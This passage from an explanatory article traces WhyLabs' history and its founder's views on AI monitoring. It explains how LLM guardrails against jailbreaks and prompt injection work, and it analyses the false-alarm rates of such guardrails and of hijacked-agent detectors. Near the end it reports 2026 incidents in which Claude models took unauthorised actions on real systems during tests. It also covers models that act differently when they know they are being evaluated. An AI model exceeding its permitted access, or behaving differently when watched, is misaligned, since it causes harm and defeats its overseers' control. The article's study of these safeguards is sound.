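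She was right that models need different measurements, but they don't necessarily need a separate product, because a general tool can add those measurements. In October 2021 New Relic, a general monitoring company, partnered with the AI-monitoring company Mona Labs to do something like this. Datadog now also sells data monitoring. Databricks, a platform on which companies store and process data, records many of the same statistics as whylogs, including the 100 most frequent values in a column. WhyLabs' answer to the procurement problem adds little for a company that already keeps its data in Databricks, because the company can monitor the data there without sending profiles to another supplier.

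Brouns also preferred libraries to larger frameworks and asked how easily he could move away from a tool that no longer met his needs. whylogs met that standard better than the paid WhyLabs platform, because a team could run the library on its own machines and send the results anywhere.

### What happened to WhyLabs

WhyLabs raised $10 million in 2021 at a valuation of $37 million, adding to the $4 million it had raised earlier. The company had 18 employees at the time and planned to double that number in 2022, according to GeekWire.

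On 23 January 2025, WhyLabs released its platform as open-source software. It kept the hosted service open to existing customers only until 9 March, which gave them about six weeks to move to another tool or run the platform themselves. In its notes on the release, WhyLabs said it would not accept outside contributions or feature requests, or change the code in response to bug reports. Anyone who wanted to build the platform also had to buy a licence for Highcharts, the software that draws some of its graphs.

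The European Commission lists an Apple deal with WhyLabs dated 24 January 2025, one day after the open-source release. According to the listing, as quoted by GeekWire, Apple would acquire the right to hire certain employees in the Americas and a "non-exclusive, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable license" to WhyLabs' intellectual property. Because the license is non-exclusive, others could use the technology too, which fits with the open-source release. GeekWire had first reported the deal from online clues, such as a LinkedIn page that listed WhyLabs as acquired by Apple. Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, explains that Apple notified the Commission because EU law requires the largest technology platforms to report their acquisitions.

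WhyLabs' closure shows that relying on a small supplier has a cost, which the break-even example leaves out. A customer that spent $100,000 on switching tools would lose about a quarter of the first year's gain. We can't tell from the deal whether monitoring pays or whether WhyLabs' approach worked. The listing doesn't include a price, so it is unclear whether investors made or lost money, and Apple may have valued the engineers more than the business or wanted them for other projects.

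The whylogs library is still available, but its development seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists the last code change as 10 January 2025, and a directory entry that Enterprise DNA added in June 2026 gives the same date. The library's page still has an invitation to sign up for the closed service. ZenML, whose machine-learning pipeline software works with whylogs, now warns users that the hosted platform is ending. A team can keep using the library but should expect to fix any problems itself as the software around it changes.

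Fiddler AI, which Visnjic named as a competitor in 2021, was still selling its tool on Amazon's marketplace in June 2026. So specialist tools are still available alongside the monitoring that Datadog and Databricks now offer.

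## Her view of AI safety as a task of daily operation

In 2021, Visnjic treated responsible AI as ordinary engineering done with more care for the people it affects. She told Datacast that responsible AI was the same as Amazon's customer obsession and operational excellence, and that engineers should apply these principles to "every line of code". She pointed out that plenty of software can put people's lives at risk. She also argued that many of AI's public failures begin with poorly collected data and with predictions that nobody measures properly.

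Suppose a hiring model rejects good applicants because its training data included few people like them. In her view, this is the same sort of failure as a bad forecast at Christmas, because the team either didn't know what was in its data or wasn't watching the predictions closely enough. This view gives engineers specific work to do, but it assumes that failures are mostly accidents, and by 2024 she was talking about people who cause them on purpose.

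### What changed with large language models

In March 2024, Visnjic told theCUBE that any developer could now build an AI application, and that LLMs bring security problems "that we haven't solved before", as SiliconANGLE quotes her. She named two, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not intend. A chatbot is more exposed to deliberate manipulation than the umbrella shop's forecasting model, because it has to accept whatever the public types, while the forecasting model uses data from tills and weather services that few people have a reason to falsify.

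A month later, WhyLabs launched the AI Control Center, which could block a prompt as well as record it. Visnjic said that passive observability tools alone were no longer sufficient because "you cannot afford a five-minute delay" in learning of a jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, *WhyLabs enhances real-time generative AI monitoring to forestall inaccurate and toxic outputs*, 2024). An hourly check is soon enough to catch a bad morning forecast if nobody places an order based on it until evening, but a chatbot that gives one customer another customer's address does harm as soon as the reply appears.

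The title of WhyLabs' post *AI Observability is Dead, Long Live AI Observability!* (2024) is more dramatic than its content justifies. Observability remained one of the product's three parts, alongside security and "optimization", which meant using the collected data to improve the application. Visnjic still wanted teams to record a model's inputs and outputs, watch for changes over time, trace each problem to its cause and fix it. The software still ran on the customer's own machines.

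Her main revision was to let software act before a person had looked at the problem. The system she described in 2021 notified somebody, who then investigated. She also moved away from keeping only statistics. A guardrail has to read every prompt in full, and WhyLabs offered to organise the raw prompts and responses for later use, although they stayed in the customer's cloud environment. A thief who broke into that store could read whole conversations, which is much worse than stealing data profiles.

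WhyLabs credited its customers with the insight that observability wasn't enough, but it also had a commercial reason to agree. Its *Ensure safe and responsible usage of Large Language Models* calls security "a key blocker" for launching LLM applications, so a company that could remove the blocker had a new product to sell.

### How a guardrail works

Suppose the umbrella shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders and returns. A guardrail of the kind Visnjic described would work like this:

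1. **Inspect the prompt.** The customer's message goes to the guardrail before it reaches the LLM. The guardrail also reads any documents that the application has looked up to help with the answer, because these could contain an injected instruction.
2. **Score it against rules.** Small, fast models estimate how closely the message resembles a known kind of trouble, such as a jailbreak or an off-topic request. If the jailbreak rule has a threshold of 0.8, a message that scores 0.85 fails.
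3. **Block or redirect.** A message that fails never reaches the LLM. The customer sees a prepared reply instead, perhaps one saying that the chatbot can only help with orders and returns.
4. **Inspect the response.** If the message passes, the LLM writes a reply, and the guardrail checks it for problems such as personal data or an invented refund policy.
5. **Log the decision.** The system keeps a record of the exchange and the scores, so that an engineer can find out later why it blocked something.
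6. **Tune the rules.** The team collects missed attacks and wrongly blocked messages, uses them as new examples, and adjusts the thresholds.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary customers. In a product brief that Microsoft hosts, WhyLabs suggested that companies first look at what the guardrail would do if they switched it on, check for false positives (harmless prompts that it flags) and then adjust its actions. This is good advice because each company then measures the error rate on its own customers.

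Visnjic said the safeguards took under 300 milliseconds. Few people would notice that delay before a reply that takes several seconds to write. The fourth step is more awkward because many chatbots display their words as the model generates them, and a guardrail that checks the whole reply has to hold it back until it is complete.

The speed also limits the size of the model that does the checking. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, and that more powerful models could catch subtler problems. WhyLabs used "purpose-built and highly optimized models", which use little enough compute to run on every message but may miss what a larger model would notice.

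### The OWASP list

Visnjic pointed to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, whose name theCUBE's article garbled, for advice on what to track. The list ranks ten kinds of security risk. Prompt injection is first, and others include tampering with a model's training data and exposing an application's hidden instructions.

The list is useful for deciding what to check, but WhyLabs went too far in saying that its guardrail "meets" it, because a list of risks isn't a test a product can pass. A guardrail that reads prompts and responses also can't show whether somebody tampered with the training data.

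Visnjic told theCUBE that companies were still working out what to measure and how to measure it consistently. Later work from 2026 suggests that consistent measurement is hard even when there is already a list of what to measure. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared the experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents, which software had sorted into the list's categories. In the best category, 93% of the incidents the software put there belonged there, compared with only 13% in the worst. The software had trouble distinguishing incidents in which someone exposed hidden instructions from those in which someone overrode them.

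### What 96% accuracy means

SiliconANGLE quotes Visnjic as saying the safeguards had "96% accuracy". Help Net Security's *WhyLabs AI Control Center offers teams real-time control over their AI applications* has nearly the same sentence, but with 93% "threat detection accuracy". WhyLabs' product page also gives 93%, "on red team benchmarks", which are test sets built around attacks, so the lower figure is probably safer to quote. Both versions of the announcement give a single accuracy figure without breaking it down into attacks caught and harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

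The breakdown matters because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 prompts are attacks, and the guardrail is right 96% of the time on both attacks and harmless prompts. It catches 96 attacks and misses four, but it also flags 4% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 3,996. Only 96 of the 4,092 flagged prompts, or about 2%, are attacks.

A guardrail could also score 96% in other ways. If half the prompts in a test are attacks, each row of this table describes a guardrail that gets 96% of the test right:

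| Performance on the test | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 96% of attacks and 96% of harmless prompts | 96 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| Catches 92% of attacks, never flags a harmless prompt | 92 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every attack, flags 8% of harmless prompts | 100 | 7,992 | 1.2% |

The shop would be very happy with the guardrail in the middle row and would probably switch off the one in the bottom row. Overall accuracy on the shop's real traffic would be an even worse guide, since a guardrail that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

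The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that fraud defences may tolerate more false alarms when a flag leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. The paper also suggests checking only the decisions where a mistake would be expensive, because attacks make up a larger share of those. The shop could apply light checks to its chatbot's answers about opening hours and save strict checks for refunds.

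### What later tests found

A more recent paper, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), shows the base-rate problem in software that searches AI agents' records for signs of prompt injection. These agents are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In 11 earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. The researchers calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the same rate, AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses an LLM to judge each action, would be right in 9.6% of its alerts when it ran on an open model.

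Abbasi and colleagues also found that a good score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. One design was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it on the same benchmark, but when they trained it on a different one, it did no better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above normal ones. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either benchmark, did much better. These detectors review finished sessions, so the exact numbers don't apply to a chatbot's guardrail, but the result is still a reason to doubt that 93% on a red-team benchmark would mean 93% at the umbrella shop.

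Published false-alarm rates vary widely with the guardrail and the test. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the guardrail Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while another, JBShield, rejected only one. At Llama Guard's rate, the shop would wrongly flag about 1,800 prompts instead of 3,996. *HE-Guardrail* attributes JBShield's low rate to a more permissive rule for detecting attacks, so the low rate doesn't mean JBShield is simply better.

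Harmless prompts that sound alarming are harder for guardrails to classify. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.80% for its own guardrail on prompts like a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. The Granite guardrail wrongly flagged 1.77% of those with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged none.

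ShieldGemma did badly on false alarms in another test, though. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that the ShieldGemma series was much more likely to flag safe content than to miss unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Researchers often choose difficult prompts for such tests, so a guardrail may raise fewer false alarms with ordinary customers. Buyers can only find out how many by trying it, so the trial period that WhyLabs recommended is more useful than published figures.

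Determined attackers can still defeat guardrails, and a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how often they will.

### Safety in operation or in the model

Visnjic's main rivals on this question think safety depends mostly on how developers train a model and test it before release. Anthropic has a team for this. According to the company's *Alignment*, the team develops methods for training its Claude models to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" and tests whether they stay that way in many circumstances.

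The best argument for this approach is that good training protects every application built on the model, including those without a guardrail. It can also deal with problems that begin in the model, such as deception, which a filter for hostile prompts isn't designed to find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer strong evidence that it can work. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, long simulated conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

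However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures. Tests before release have a further weakness, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as "eval-awareness". A model may recognise that it is being tested, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. OpenAI uses fixed tests, but it also monitors models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

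Visnjic's case is strongest for companies that use somebody else's model. The umbrella shop can't retrain the model, and the model's developer can't know that this chatbot should never give legal advice or promise a refund after 30 days. The shop can write those rules into a guardrail and change them the same afternoon. It can also respond to an attack that nobody had thought of when the developer tested the model.

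The two approaches also work together. Suppose a well-trained model refuses 950 of 1,000 attacks, and a guardrail catches 960 of the same 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, only about two attacks will get past both. But an attack that gets past the model is probably more likely than average to get past the guardrail too. In the worst case, 40 attacks would succeed, as many as with the guardrail alone.

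Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that when the company's detection systems find harmful outputs, staff can change how they train the model or adjust the instructions given to a model already in use. This is close to the loop Visnjic recommended, except that the developer can also change the model.

Developers have kept the slower kind of monitoring too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that prompts Claude, after each reply, to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. The system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates don't account for any harmful conversations that both systems missed. If 100 of 100,000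 conversations were harmful, the same rates would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. That would be a poor basis for blocking people, but reviewers can start with the most urgent cases.

Zhang and colleagues say that since the system began running in June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, each of which may look harmless. In November 2026, Anthropic released a tool that looks for this pattern among business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the data stays in the customer's own cloud, much as it did with WhyLabs. A review that takes hours can still expose a campaign that lasts for weeks, though Visnjic was right that a team can't wait five minutes to stop a single bad reply.

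Monitors that read only text may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers are increasingly worried about this because models may do more of their thinking internally, outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity. A guardrail could still catch a customer's jailbreak attempt by reading the prompt. But the umbrella shop can't inspect the internal activity of a model it rents, so it would have to rely on the developer for that monitoring.

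Several incidents in 2026 involved failures of both kinds. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In three cases, the models had internet access because of an error in setting up the test environment. In a fourth, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better operations might have kept the models off the internet in the first three cases. The fourth would have required something different, such as detecting and stopping the unauthorised actions. A filter for hostile prompts would probably have helped little in any of the cases, since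 nobody was trying to jailbreak the model.

Incidents like these raise the question of whether people could lose control of a more capable AI system, but Visnjic expresses no view on this or on catastrophic risk from AI in the interviews and remarks that survive as text. She may have discussed these risks in a recording or in private, and her silence in print doesn't show that she dismissed them.
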